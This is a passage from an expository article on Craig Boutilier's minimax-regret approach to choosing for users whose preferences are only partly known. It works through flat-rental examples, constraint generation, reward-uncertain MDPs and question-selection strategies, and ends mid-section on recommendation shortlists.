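# Craig Boutilier's minimax-regret approach to decisions under uncertain preferences

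## How should a system choose for someone whose preferences it only partly knows?

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they want, so that software can choose or recommend something for them. Decision theorists represent what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the person values it. Software that had this function could score every option and choose the highest. In many practical problems, the software has the options (the flats on the market, the cars a rental firm can supply, the treatments for a disease) but not the function, which differs from one user to the next. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his colleagues developed a way to choose in this situation. Boutilier received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1992 and later chaired its computer science department. He has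 worked at Google since 2015 and is now Principal Scientist there, according to Google Research's profile *Craig Boutilier*.

Asking someone for their whole utility function is usually impractical, because the number of possible outcomes multiplies with every attribute and people find it hard to put numbers on their own values. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that if utility functions can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best joint option for even two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

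Much of the effort of learning all of a user's preferences would be wasted. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, pointed out that a user's feelings about products nobody can supply don't affect the choice, and neither does the exact order of options that are certainly worse than some other option. A small part of the utility function is often enough to find the best option, or one close to it. So the system needs a rule for choosing when it knows only that part.

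### Max regret and the three flats

The system starts from what it does know. Answers to earlier questions, together with common sense, rule some utility functions out, and those that remain make up the feasible utility set, U. The set is usually infinite, since a statement such as "closeness to work counts for at least 30 percent" leaves a continuum of possibilities. Boutilier and colleagues build the criterion on top of U in stages. The pairwise regret of option x against option x′ is the most utility the user could lose if the system picks x when it could have picked x′:

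R(x, x′, U) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

One can picture an adversary who waits for the system to choose and then gives the user whichever utility function in U makes the choice look worst. If the adversary may also name the alternative, the result is the max regret of x:

MR(x, U) = max over available x′ of R(x, x′, U)

The alternative that the adversary names is the witness. Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any available option achieves:

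MMR(U) = min over available x of MR(x, U)

The minimax-regret rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret over U, the set of utility functions the user might have. That smallest value is written MMR(U). When it is zero, the recommended option is at least as good as every other under every utility function in U, so further questions about the user's preferences could not improve the choice.

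These definitions require numerical utilities. If the system knew the person's full ranking of the options, it could pick the best one without numbers. But when it knows only part of their preferences, it may settle for an option that isn't the best, so it has to know how much worse that option could be, which a ranking doesn't show.

Suppose a system is choosing among three flats, each with a score for closeness to work and a score for space. The user's utility is w × closeness + (1 − w) × space, and the system knows only that w lies between 0.3 and 1.

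| Flat | Closeness | Space | Utility | Lowest utility | Max regret | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 3 | 4 | B, at w = 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 | 10 | A, at w = 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | A, at w = 1 |

Compared with the other flats, A does worst for a user with w = 0.3, who values A at 3 and B at 7. Choosing A over B loses this user 4. That is the smallest worst-case loss in the column, so minimax regret picks A.

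Maximin, an older cautious rule, picks the option with the highest guaranteed utility, which here is C. This is an odd choice, because either A or B is worth at least 5 whatever w is, so C is never this user's best flat. Maximin picks C because A could be worth as little as 3, and it doesn't account for how much the user might give up by taking C.

Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced minimax regret in 1951, called maximin "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, supports this criticism with an example in which a planner who uses maximin to choose between medical treatments ignores the data from a randomised trial, whatever the results. In a small numerical comparison in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios. Choosing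 by the worst cost, as maximin does, gave an average cost of 0.343, while choosing by maximum regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew the probabilities and minimised the average directly would get 0.325 on the same assumptions, so minimax regret does almost as well in this setting.

### An old rule for a new kind of uncertainty

Savage's rule was for people who do not know what will happen. Anderson and Zachary's example is an energy planner who knows what each outcome would be worth but does not know how many British homes will burn hydrogen in 2040.

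Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, applied the rule to the opposite case, in which the system has the outcome of each option, or at least the probabilities of its possible outcomes, but lacks information about how much the user values them. A UCP-network is a diagram that breaks a utility function into small tables, each covering a few attributes. The three authors assumed that a user could fill in the tables fairly easily but that the weights for trading one table off against another would remain unknown. They computed regret over all the weights still possible and called the minimax-regret choice reasonable "in the absence of distributional information", meaning when the system has no probabilities for the weights.

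Decision analysts had already worked with partly known weights. In one approach, imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory, the analyst collects constraints on the weights until one option beats all the others under every remaining weight. The approach generally offered no way to choose an option before that point. In the example, no flat beats both others for every w from 0.3 to 1, so the analyst would have to ask more questions and could recommend nothing in the meantime. Minimax regret always yields a recommendation, along with the most it could fall short of the best option.

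Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, built an elicitation method around the rule. They remarked in a footnote that decision analysts appeared never to have applied it to imprecisely known utilities. That was slightly too strong, and the 2006 paper implicitly corrects it by citing Salo and Hämäläinen (2001), *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*, alongside Boutilier's own work. PRIME lets decision makers give ranges instead of exact judgements and stop early if they accept that another option may be worth more. Salo and Hämäläinen's later review, *Preference Programming*, describes the minimax regret rule as appealing because it shows the person how much value is still at stake, and therefore whether to keep answering questions.

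In Boutilier's approach, "regret" measures how much worse off a user could be because the software doesn't fully know her preferences. She may know perfectly well that space matters more to her than closeness, but the software has not found this out. Economists had used the word since the early 1980s for the pain of finding out that another choice would have turned out better, and had built theories of human behaviour on that feeling. Boutilier and colleagues say explicitly that they are not studying the user's feelings, so evidence about whether people feel or anticipate regret neither helps nor hurts the case for using their measure.

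### The case for probabilities

The main alternative to minimax regret is Bayesian elicitation, which puts a probability distribution over utility functions, updates it with each answer, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the user's utility function as the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions without seeing the true situation. Each question carries a penalty, each answer has a known chance of being wrong, and the process ends when the system makes its recommendation.

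The two approaches can disagree sharply. Utility is linear in w, so each flat's expected utility depends only on the mean of w. If the flat-hunting system's prior gives w a mean of 0.35, the expected utilities are 3.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 4 for C. The Bayesian system therefore picks B, which has the largest max regret of the three.

Suppose the prior describes a population in which thirteen users in every fourteen have w = 0.3 and the fourteenth has w = 1, which gives a mean of 0.35. If the system recommends B to everybody, thirteen get their best flat and the fourteenth gets a flat worth 0 when one worth 10 was available. If it recommends A, thirteen lose 4 each and the fourteenth loses nothing. The average loss is about 0.7 with B and 3.7 with A, so anyone who trusts those proportions and cares about the average user should choose B.

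Boutilier and colleagues doubted that a system would often have a prior over users' utility functions that it could trust. Utility functions are complicated, so a reasonable prior for a wide range of users is hard to construct, and computing with one requires approximations that reduce its theoretical advantage. Upper and lower bounds on utilities are easier to obtain, keep up to date, and compute with.

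The 2006 paper also argues that a choice that is good on average is "cold comfort" to the person for whom it turns out badly, and reports that some procurement clients had asked for guarantees instead of the probabilities the software offered. Max regret provides a guarantee. It also caps the expected loss under every prior that stays within U. A's average loss above was 3.7, and no distribution of w between 0.3 and 1 could raise it above 4, while B's is capped only at 10.

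Boutilier found another problem with the Bayesian approach, which averages over possible utility functions. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the choices it implies, but it gives that function ten times the influence on the average. According to the 2002 paper, the averaging makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions". Boutilier (2003) warned in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* that the resulting decisions are sensitive to how one represents utility.

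Minimax regret has no advantage here, because it compares a loss under one utility function with a loss under another and so needs a common scale just as much. If we state the utilities of the w = 0.3 users above on a scale three times as large, A's max regret rises to 12, B's stays at 10 and C's becomes 9, so the rule switches to C. Wang and Boutilier fix the scale by convention, giving every user's best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0, and a Bayesian can adopt the same convention.

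Critics make two closely related complaints about minimax regret, that it is too cautious and that it ignores probabilities. A letting agency with records of thousands of earlier clients might know the thirteen-to-one split quite well, but minimax regret makes no use of that information.

A system that drops the prior still depends on arbitrary inputs. Anderson and Zachary observe that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a very few extreme scenarios. In the flats example, if the system had set the lower limit of w at 0.1 instead of 0.3, A's max regret would be 8 and C's would still be 6, so the rule would pick C. Bounds may be easier to obtain than a prior, but the choice depends on exactly where they lie, and the values between them don't affect it.

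Salo and Hämäläinen report simulations in which rules based on central values, such as choosing the option whose range of possible utility has the highest midpoint, tend to give a lower expected loss than other rules, including minimax regret. They treat the finding as tentative because it depends on assumptions such as the absence of correlations among the options. Minimax regret is designed to limit the worst case, and the simulations suggest that it gives up some average performance to do so, as one would expect. That trade-off seems worthwhile where a system has little data on its users or where one bad decision would be very harmful. For a service with good records and low stakes, the Bayesian choice looks better.

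### Options that nobody chooses

The oldest objection to minimax regret, which is unrelated to priors, is that adding an option can change which of the original options it selects, even when the new option is not chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff noticed this in 1954. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether a person should take A or C ought not to depend on whether an option they won't take is available.

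Suppose a fourth flat, D, comes on the market with closeness 0 and space 14. A user with w = 0.3 values it at 9.8, which is 6.8 more than A, so A's max regret rises from 4 to 6.8. C's max regret stays at 6, because its worst case is still the user with w = 1, who prefers A. B and D both have a max regret of 10. Adding D therefore changes the recommendation from A to C, even though D itself is not recommended.

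The recommendation is now C, although nothing about the user has changed. If A and C were the only flats, the maximum regret would be 1 for A and 6 for C, so the system would recommend A. A landlord letting C could therefore benefit from getting D onto the list. Anderson and Zachary raise this worry about public planners who choose among projects proposed by competing firms. They add that pairwise comparisons by max regret can form a cycle, in which each option is preferred to the next and the last is preferred to the first. Adding D doesn't change the midpoint rule's scores for the other flats, because the rule scores each flat separately. D scores 4.9 and A scores 6.5, so the rule still recommends A.

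Defenders of minimax regret have questioned the principle it violates. Manski notes that Chernoff supported the principle only with his own sense of what is reasonable, and that Amartya Sen held in 1993 that such axioms cannot settle the matter apart from the context of the decision. Manski himself asks whether the violation harms anyone. When the minimax-regret choice is unique, he argues, no other available option is at least as good in every case and better in some. This is true of C in the four-flat problem, but it offers little reassurance there because it covers only the options on the list, which don't include a coin toss between A and B. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 for every w, against 4 for C, so no prior would lead a Bayesian to choose C.

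Only a new option that would be strictly the best in some case can shift the choice from one old option to another. The economist Jörg Stoye included a condition of this sort among the axioms from which he derived minimax regret, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Flat D can shift the choice because it is the best of the four whenever w is below about 0.58. A flat with closeness 3 and space 5 is never the best, so adding it would leave all the other flats' max regrets unchanged. D is therefore relevant in one sense, since a recommendation of A might now leave the user further from the best available option. It is still hard to accept that this should count in favour of C.

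The same dependence means that the guarantee can fail when the options change. The system could truthfully have told the user that A was within 4 of her best flat, but this stopped being true when D became available. A fully learned utility function would still apply. Zilberstein and colleagues were eliciting values for the allocation of donor hearts, where the set of workable policies changes with the supply of donors and with clinical practice. They therefore asked people to compare hypothetical results, including ones that current policies might not be able to produce, and learned a utility function that can be applied to both current and future policies. Because they assumed a linear function, this took only about 40 comparisons per participant. Full elicitation may be the better choice when the function is that simple and the options keep changing.

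Boutilier and colleagues answer the charge of pessimism by noting that the first recommendation is only a starting point. They report that relatively few questions bring max regret down to very low levels, often to zero. In the three-flat problem, the system needs to ask only whether closeness matters to the user at least as much as space. If she says yes, A is the best flat for every w that remains, and if she says no, B is. Maximin, minimax regret and expected utility then all lead to the same choice.

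The reply has merit, but it supports asking questions more than it supports minimax regret, since a Bayesian system can ask the same question and benefit just as much from the answer. It doesn't help when a user leaves before the regret has fallen, because the recommendation then depends entirely on the criterion. It also assumes the answers are correct. The 2002 model allowed for user errors, but under the regret rule a single wrong answer can remove the user's true utility function from U, and the system will keep reporting a guarantee that no longer holds. The 2006 paper lists robustness to users' errors as future work.

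## How can the lowest-regret option be found among billions?

With three flats, a person can work out minimax regret by comparing every option with every other. But Boutilier and colleagues described rental cars with 26 attributes, such as size, manufacturer and luggage capacity, which combine in 61,917,360,000 ways. Hard constraints rule out some combinations (for example, no luxury sedan has a four-cylinder engine), and each permitted combination is called a configuration. Comparing every combination with every other would take about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, or more than 120,000 years at a billion a second. The system would also need bounds on the user's utility for every configuration.

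### Adding up small utility functions

The simplest remedy is to score each attribute separately and add the scores, but then the value of a pool can't depend on the size of the yard. A generalized additive utility function allows such interactions. It is a sum of local functions, each covering a few attributes:

u(x) = Σ f_k(x[k])

Here x[k] is the part of configuration x that the k-th local function covers, and an attribute can appear in several local functions. Any utility function fits this form, because a single local function could cover all the attributes. The method therefore saves work only when each local function covers few attributes. Peter Fishburn showed in 1967 that a particular grouping of attributes represents a person's utility exactly if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the settings within each group, even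 if the lotteries combine the groups differently.

Suppose a house buyer's utility is f₁(yard, pool) + f₂(yard, park), and the system knows only a range for each local value. Three houses near a park might look like this:

| House | Yard and pool | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large yard, pool | 6 to 9 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | Large yard, no pool | 3 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Small yard, no pool | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 |

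The pairwise regret of house 2 against house 3 is (4 − 3) + (5 − 3) = 3, because an adversary gives house 3 its highest local values and house 2 its lowest. Against house 1, the first local function contributes 9 − 3 = 6. The second contributes nothing, because both houses have a large yard near a park, which is worth the same to the buyer in either house. Subtracting the lowest total for house 2 from the highest total for house 1 would give 7, which is too high because the same yard and park would count as 4 in house 1 and 3 in house 2.

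Pairwise regret is a sum of local terms, each of which is zero when the two configurations agree on the attributes it covers. A standard integer-programming solver, which optimises a linear total when some variables must be whole numbers, can therefore find the max regret of a given configuration. It needs one yes-or-no variable for each local value instead of one for each configuration.

### Building a short list of rivals

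Finding the configuration with the smallest max regret is harder, because each candidate has to face every possible rival. Written as a single program, the problem has one constraint per rival, which could mean billions of constraints. Boutilier and colleagues used constraint generation, a common technique in operations research that adds constraints only as they turn out to matter:

1. Start a list with any one permitted configuration.
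2. Find the configuration whose max regret is smallest when only the rivals on the list count. Its regret against the list is a lower bound on minimax regret, because leaving out rivals can only make an option look better.
3. Compute this configuration's true max regret, allowing every rival. This is an upper bound on minimax regret, because the system could recommend the configuration as it stands.
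4. If the two numbers are equal, stop. Otherwise add the witness to the list and return to step 2.

With the three flats, starting with C as the only rival, the procedure takes three rounds:

| Round | Rivals on the list | Choice | Lower bound | True max regret | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 0 | 6 | A |
| 2 | C, A | A | 1 | 4 | B |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | 4 | 4 | B |

C starts with zero regret because it is compared only with itself. Once A is on the list, C's regret is 6 and A's is only 1, so the solver switches to A. Adding B raises A's regret to 4, but the other two flats have higher regret, so A remains the choice and the bounds meet. Every flat ends up on the list, so the procedure saves no work here. It helps in large problems, where most configurations are never the worst rival of a serious candidate.

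The system can also stop early. After the second round, it could recommend A with a guarantee that the user would lose at most 4, and the lower bound at that point shows that no flat has a max regret below 1. In one run of the car-rental problem, the solver generated ten constraints in 1.7 seconds and thirty in 8.9 seconds, and finished with 57 after 24.62 seconds. The lower bound rose fastest at the beginning, so a system that had to answer within a few seconds would still have had a good estimate of the minimax regret.

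Two shortcuts save more time. Before the last round, which needs an exact solution, the solver can use any configuration that exposes a new damaging rival to advance the search, even if it isn't the best one. The system can also keep its list of rivals from one question to the next, because a single answer usually changes the problem only slightly.

### Answers that link several values

Subtracting bounds works only when each local value can vary independently of the others. The answer to a comparison query makes them dependent. Suppose flat A is worth between 3 and 10 to the user and flat B between 0 and 7, with no known relation between the two values. If she says she prefers A to B, neither range shrinks, but A's regret against B falls from 4 to 0. A program that subtracts bounds would still compute 4.

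For such cases, Boutilier and colleagues treated the local values as variables in the program and wrote each answer as a linear inequality between them. The total then contains products of an unknown value and a yes-or-no variable for whether the rival has that setting. A linear solver can't handle these products directly, so a new variable replaces each one. The new variable can't exceed the unknown value, or a ceiling that drops to zero when the rival lacks the setting. Because the solver maximises regret, it raises the new variable to the lower of these two limits, which equals the product.

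The system now adds the witness to its list paired with a particular utility function, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. The 2006 experiments used only independent bounds, so they don't measure the slowdown from comparison answers.

### How fast it ran

Boutilier and colleagues tested constraint generation on car rental and on a real-estate problem, with bounds they chose by hand:

| | Car rental | Real estate |
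|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26 | 20 |
| Combinations | 61,917,360,000 | 47,775,744 |
| Local functions | 36 | 29 |
| Local values | 435 | 160 |
| Constraints generated | 63 | 7 |
| Time | 15 seconds | 0.48 seconds |

These times come from 3.0 GHz PCs running CPLEX 9.0, a commercial solver, so current hardware and software should be considerably faster. The number of constraints poorly predicts the solving time. In an earlier version of the work, *Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2003), the car-rental problem needed only 7 constraints but took 40 seconds.

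Faster computers don't remove the underlying difficulty, because the computation time and the number of constraints grew exponentially with the number of attributes and local functions on randomly generated problems. Even so, the list of rivals averaged only 47 out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶ for problems with 30 attributes. Tighter bounds cut the time exponentially, so the first calculation, before the user has answered any questions, is usually the slowest.

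The researchers also specified which attributes belong together in the utility function, and left learning this structure from users for later. If a buyer's taste for pools depends on the climate and no local function covers both, the guarantee can fail, as it can after a wrong answer.

Local functions that share an attribute create a further problem. In the house example, adding 1 to f₁ and subtracting 1 from f₂ for every large yard would leave every house's total unchanged. A question about the value of "large yard, no pool" in f₁ therefore has no definite answer unless something fixes the scale. Boutilier and colleagues noted that amounts of money would fix it. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, offered a more general solution, which measures local values against a reference configuration and gives each local function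 a weight.

Utility then contains products of weights and local values, but the system can keep the program linear by calculating the local regrets first, as long as no answer links local values from different functions. Their version of the car-rental problem, with 13 local functions and 378 parameters, took about one second to re-solve after each answer. They needed no integer programming for a database of 186 flats, because the system could compare the listed flats directly and use a short list of rivals to avoid checking every pair.

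### When the options are policies

Renting a car is a single decision, but a system that assigns computing power to servers must decide again whenever demand changes. A Markov decision process describes such a problem with a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies what to do in every state. Even a process with ten states and five actions has almost ten million policies that pick one fixed action per state.

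Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treated policies as the options and the reward function as the unknown. They assumed that the system knows the probabilities, which it can often learn by observation, but has only bounds on the rewards, which depend on what a particular user wants. Let f(s, a) be how often policy f is expected to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by this frequency, so its regret against another policy g under reward function r is

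Σ r(s, a) × [g(s, a) − f(s, a)]

This has the same form as regret between configurations, and a term is zero wherever the two policies take an action equally often. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on the same linearity to handle uncertain rewards, but with maximin instead of minimax regret.

Policies here may also choose at random, which can lower max regret. In the flats example, recommending A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7 limits the expected loss to about 2.9 for every user, compared with 4 for A alone. Allowing random choices also makes it easy to find the best policy against a short list of rivals, because the problem becomes a linear program with no whole-number variables.

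Finding the witness is the slow step. Maximin methods can often work backwards through a process one stage at a time, but doing this with regret would let the adversary assign different rewards to the same action at different times, although the user has only one reward function. Regan and Boutilier therefore used a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of state and action, which was practical only for small processes. Dropping the requirement that these variables be whole numbers made the computation far faster, with an average error well under 10 percent. However, the resulting minimax regret is only a lower bound, so it can't serve as a guarantee to the user.

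In simulations with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. A second test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 90 states and 900 pairs of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The system asked about only 12 percent of the pairs, because the rewards for the rest made too little difference to the choice of policy.

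In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), the same two researchers sped up the search for the witness. A nondominated policy is optimal under at least one reward function the user might have. The witness must be nondominated, because an adversary who has chosen a reward function will always pick the best policy for it. A system with a list of these policies can solve a small linear program for each one and take the worst result. On processes with three to seven states, this was about ten times faster than the mixed integer program.

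To build the list, their algorithm takes a policy already on it and changes the action in one state. If the changed policy beats every policy on the list under some possible reward function, the algorithm adds the best policy for that function. The list can become very long as the number of unknown parameters in the reward function grows. In processes with 64 states, it averaged about 10 policies with four unknown parameters and about 6,100 with eight, and the longer lists took about 22 hours to compute.

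A partial list of policies is often enough. In a problem with 256 states and six reward parameters, a list of 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 percent, and each regret calculation took under 0.4 seconds. Regan and Boutilier also proved that if the best policy on the list is within ε of the true optimum for every reward function, the recommended policy's max regret is at most 2ε above the minimum.

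The 2010 algorithm didn't calculate ε, so Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, developed one that did. They tested it on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. A caregiver would have to say how to weigh progress on the task against the intrusiveness of the prompts. The algorithm started with fewer than 5 percent of the nondominated policies. While waiting for each simulated answer, it removed policies that earlier answers had ruled out and added new ones. It found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. When the list of policies was fixed, it stalled after about 40 questions, and max regret was still at 18 percent of its starting level.

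Huan Xu and Shie Mannor showed in 2009 that minimising max regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), Lutz, Vos and colleagues proved a similar result for a finite set of possible processes that may differ in both rewards and probabilities, when the policy must pick a fixed action in each state. They also studied systems that learn which process they face just before acting and can then choose among policies prepared in advance. Going from one prepared policy to two reduced max regret the most, often to nearly zero.

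## Which questions should the system ask, and when can it stop?

A system that uses minimax regret can make a recommendation at any time, but the guarantee that comes with it may be too weak to be useful. Boutilier and colleagues therefore put the calculation inside a loop:

1. Compute minimax regret over the feasible utility set U.
2. If it is below a chosen threshold, recommend the option that achieves it and stop.
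3. Otherwise, ask the user a question.
4. Remove every utility function that conflicts with the answer from U, and return to step 1.

An answer can only shrink U, which leaves the adversary fewer utility functions to choose from, so minimax regret never rises. With the three flats, it starts at 4. A system with a threshold of 5 would recommend flat A immediately, while one with a threshold of 1 would have to ask a question. If the threshold is zero, the system keeps asking until it can prove that its recommendation is the best option. It can also stop when another question probably isn't worth the user's effort, or let the user decide when to stop.

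### Gambles, bounds and comparisons

A bound query asks whether one utility value lies above a given number. Few people could say whether a flat is worth more than 6.5 to them, so the system can phrase the query as a standard gamble, a choice between an outcome and a lottery. For example, it can ask whether the user would rather have flat A or a lottery that gives a 65 percent chance of a flat scoring 10 for both closeness and space and a 35 percent chance of one scoring 0 for both. The lottery is worth 6.5 to every user, so a user who prefers A values A above 6.5. Since A is worth 10w, her w must be above 0.65. The flats in the lottery don't have to be on the market.

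A gamble over complete rental cars would involve 26 attributes, and Braziunas and Boutilier cite earlier research indicating that people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six. They therefore proposed local queries. A local query about a house's yard and pool mentions only those attributes and the few that interact with them, and asks the user to assume that everything else stays the same. The system still has to ask some questions about complete products to learn how much each local function counts.

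Comparison queries ask which of two options the user prefers, and they are usually easier to answer. With the flats, "A or B?" asks whether closeness matters to the user at least as much as space. Either answer settles the choice and reduces max regret to zero, even though it only narrows w to between 0.5 and 1 if she says A, or between 0.3 and 0.5 if she says B.

Reducing uncertainty about the user doesn't necessarily improve the decision. The gamble about flat A cuts the range of w exactly in half, but it is a worse question. If the user prefers the lottery, w could be anything from 0.3 to 0.65, and she could lose 3 or more whichever flat the system recommends.

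### Scoring a question by its answers

Wang and Boutilier compared three rules that score a question by how much the answer would lower minimax regret. One counts only the less helpful answer, one gives both answers equal weight, and one weights each answer by its probability. For the flats, assuming that every w from 0.3 to 1 is equally likely, the scores are:

| Question | Minimax regret after each answer | Worst-case improvement | Average improvement | Expected improvement |
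|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A: 0, B: 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B or C? | B: 2, C: 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| A or C? | A: 2, C: 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Is w above 0.65? | Yes: 0, No: 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

"B or C?" and "A or C?" have the same average improvement. But the more helpful answer, C, has a probability of 4/7 for "B or C?" and only 1/7 for "A or C?", so "B or C?" has the higher expected improvement.

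In larger problems, the worst-case rule often stalls because every question has at least one answer that wouldn't lower minimax regret. The rule then scores every question at zero, even though the other answer might lower regret a lot. The average rule can also stall. It may ask whether a number exceeds its highest possible value, because a "yes" would be very informative. The user can only say "no", so the system learns nothing and asks the same question again. Expected improvement avoids this by giving the impossible answer no weight. Wang and Boutilier proved that while minimax regret is above zero, some question always has a positive expected improvement.

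The questions are standard gambles, which can have any probability of winning, so there are infinitely many to choose from. As this probability rises, a "yes" becomes more informative and a "no" less so. Plotted against the probability, minimax regret after either answer is a series of straight segments, so the system can find the best gamble for each outcome by checking each segment. The computation grows linearly with the number of outcomes and at most quadratically with the number of decisions.

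Their main test simulated an agent bidding in three auctions at once. The agent could bid low, medium or high in each, which gave it 27 possible decisions, and there were 8 possible outcomes, one for each set of goods it might win. Over 40 trials with randomly drawn utility functions, expected improvement brought the average guarantee below 0.1 within 20 questions, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. The average rule reached only 0.18 after 40 questions. The worst-case rule stalled within five questions in every trial, with an average guarantee of 0.8. Even random gambles did better than the average rule here, though not in a larger version with four auctions.

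The researchers also measured true regret, the amount each simulated user would actually have lost by taking the recommendation. With expected improvement, true regret fell below 0.1 after 5 questions and was close to zero within 20. The guarantee took 40 questions to reach 0.04, so the second 20 mostly served to prove that the recommendation was good. A real system can't observe true regret, so if it waits for a strict guarantee, it will often keep asking questions after it has found the right option.

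Expected improvement needs a probability distribution over utility functions, which minimax regret was meant to avoid. But the system uses the distribution only to pick questions. The recommendation and its guarantee depend only on U, so a wrong distribution may lead the system to waste questions but can't make the guarantee false.

Wang and Boutilier tested this on flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with simulated users whose preferences were fairly similar. Given a rough approximation of the true distribution of utility functions, the system found the best flight within four questions in every trial. Regret still fell quickly when the system wrongly assumed that all of them were equally likely. Choosing questions seems a good use for a prior that is informative but not reliable enough to decide the recommendation.

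All three rules are myopic, meaning they look only one question ahead. A question that achieves little by itself may be valuable in combination with others, but planning whole sequences takes too much computation for most problems.

### Asking about the current choice and its witness

Wang and Boutilier's calculations compare every decision with every other, which is impossible with billions of configurations. For problems this large, Boutilier and colleagues tested several strategies in 2006 that need less computation. All of them used bound queries about the local values that make up a generalized additive utility function.

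Under the halve-largest-gap strategy, the system picks the local value with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds and asks whether the value lies above the midpoint, (upper + lower)/2. This strategy has a limit on the number of questions. Let n be the number of local values, and let m be the sum of the largest gap in each local function. The upper and lower bounds on any configuration's total utility are then at most m apart. Consider the configuration with the highest upper bound. No rival can be worth more than that bound, and the configuration itself is worth at least the bound minus m. Its max regret is therefore at most m, and so is minimax regret.

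If all the gaps start equal, n questions halve each of them and therefore halve m. Minimax regret is then at most ε after n × log₂(m/ε) questions. For example, if there are ten local functions with four local values each, and every gap is 8, then n is 40 and m is 80. The first 40 questions reduce m to 40, and a total of 160 questions reduces it to 5, because log₂(80/5) = 4.

Having a limit in advance is useful, and Zilberstein and colleagues note that a 2004 version of the regret approach had none. But halve-largest-gap ignores which configurations are available, so it asks many questions about features of products that nobody can supply.

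Under the current-solution strategy, the system asks only about local values that appear in its current choice or in the witness. It picks the value with the widest gap between its bounds and again asks about the midpoint. If the answer raises the lower bound on part of the current choice, or lowers the upper bound on part of the witness, the current choice's regret relative to the witness falls. The opposite answer may not reduce regret immediately.

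Boutilier and colleagues also proposed a version that asks the user to compare the current choice with the witness, but they did not test it in these experiments. In the flats example, the current choice is A and the witness is B, so the system would ask "A or B?", which is the best question in the table.

None of these strategies asks a question whose answer could contradict what the user has already said. This spares her from resolving inconsistencies, but it also means that the system can't detect a mistaken answer.

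The optimistic-pessimistic strategy is an approximation in which the system asks about the configuration with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility. In the flats example, these are A and C. The strategy takes little computation because finding the two configurations requires only two ordinary optimisations and no regret calculation.

The researchers ran each strategy with 45 simulated users who answered every question correctly. The current-solution strategy gave these results:

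| | Car rental | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret at the start, as a share of the best option's utility | About 18% | 40% |
| Minimax regret after questioning | Under 2% after 80 questions | Under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Seconds per question | 83 | 14 |
| Seconds per question with a time limit | 5 | 5 |
| Seconds per question, optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A five-second limit on constraint generation gave the system only an approximate solution, but its questions were almost as good as those based on an exact one. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy did nearly as well on both problems. Its 0.1-second time excludes the regret calculations the system would still occasionally need to decide whether to stop. Halve-largest-gap reduced regret much more slowly, despite its guarantee.

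Eighty questions is far too many for someone renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues chose large problems to test the computation, and argued that asking that many questions would be reasonable for high-stakes purchases.

Braziunas and Boutilier later refined the current-solution strategy by also considering how much each local value contributes to regret. On their version of the car-rental problem, regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the utility models and starting bounds differed. Local comparisons alone worked well for about the first ten questions, but after that they reduced regret less than strategies that included bound queries. A system could therefore start with local comparisons, which are easier to answer, and add questions about gambles only if the user wants a tighter guarantee.

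### When the best shortlist is also the best question

Shopping sites often show several products at once. The user may buy one, or her choice may tell the system more about her preferences. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that, when the system looks one question ahead, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best question that asks the user to choose from that many options. The system therefore doesn't have to trade off showing products likely to please her against showing products that reveal more about her preferences.

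To score a shortlist, they let the adversary pick a utility function and then let the user take her favourite item from the list. The shortlist's regret is the most she could lose compared with having every option available. To score the same items as a question, they take the highest minimax regret that could remain after she names her favourite. For pairs of flats, the scores are:

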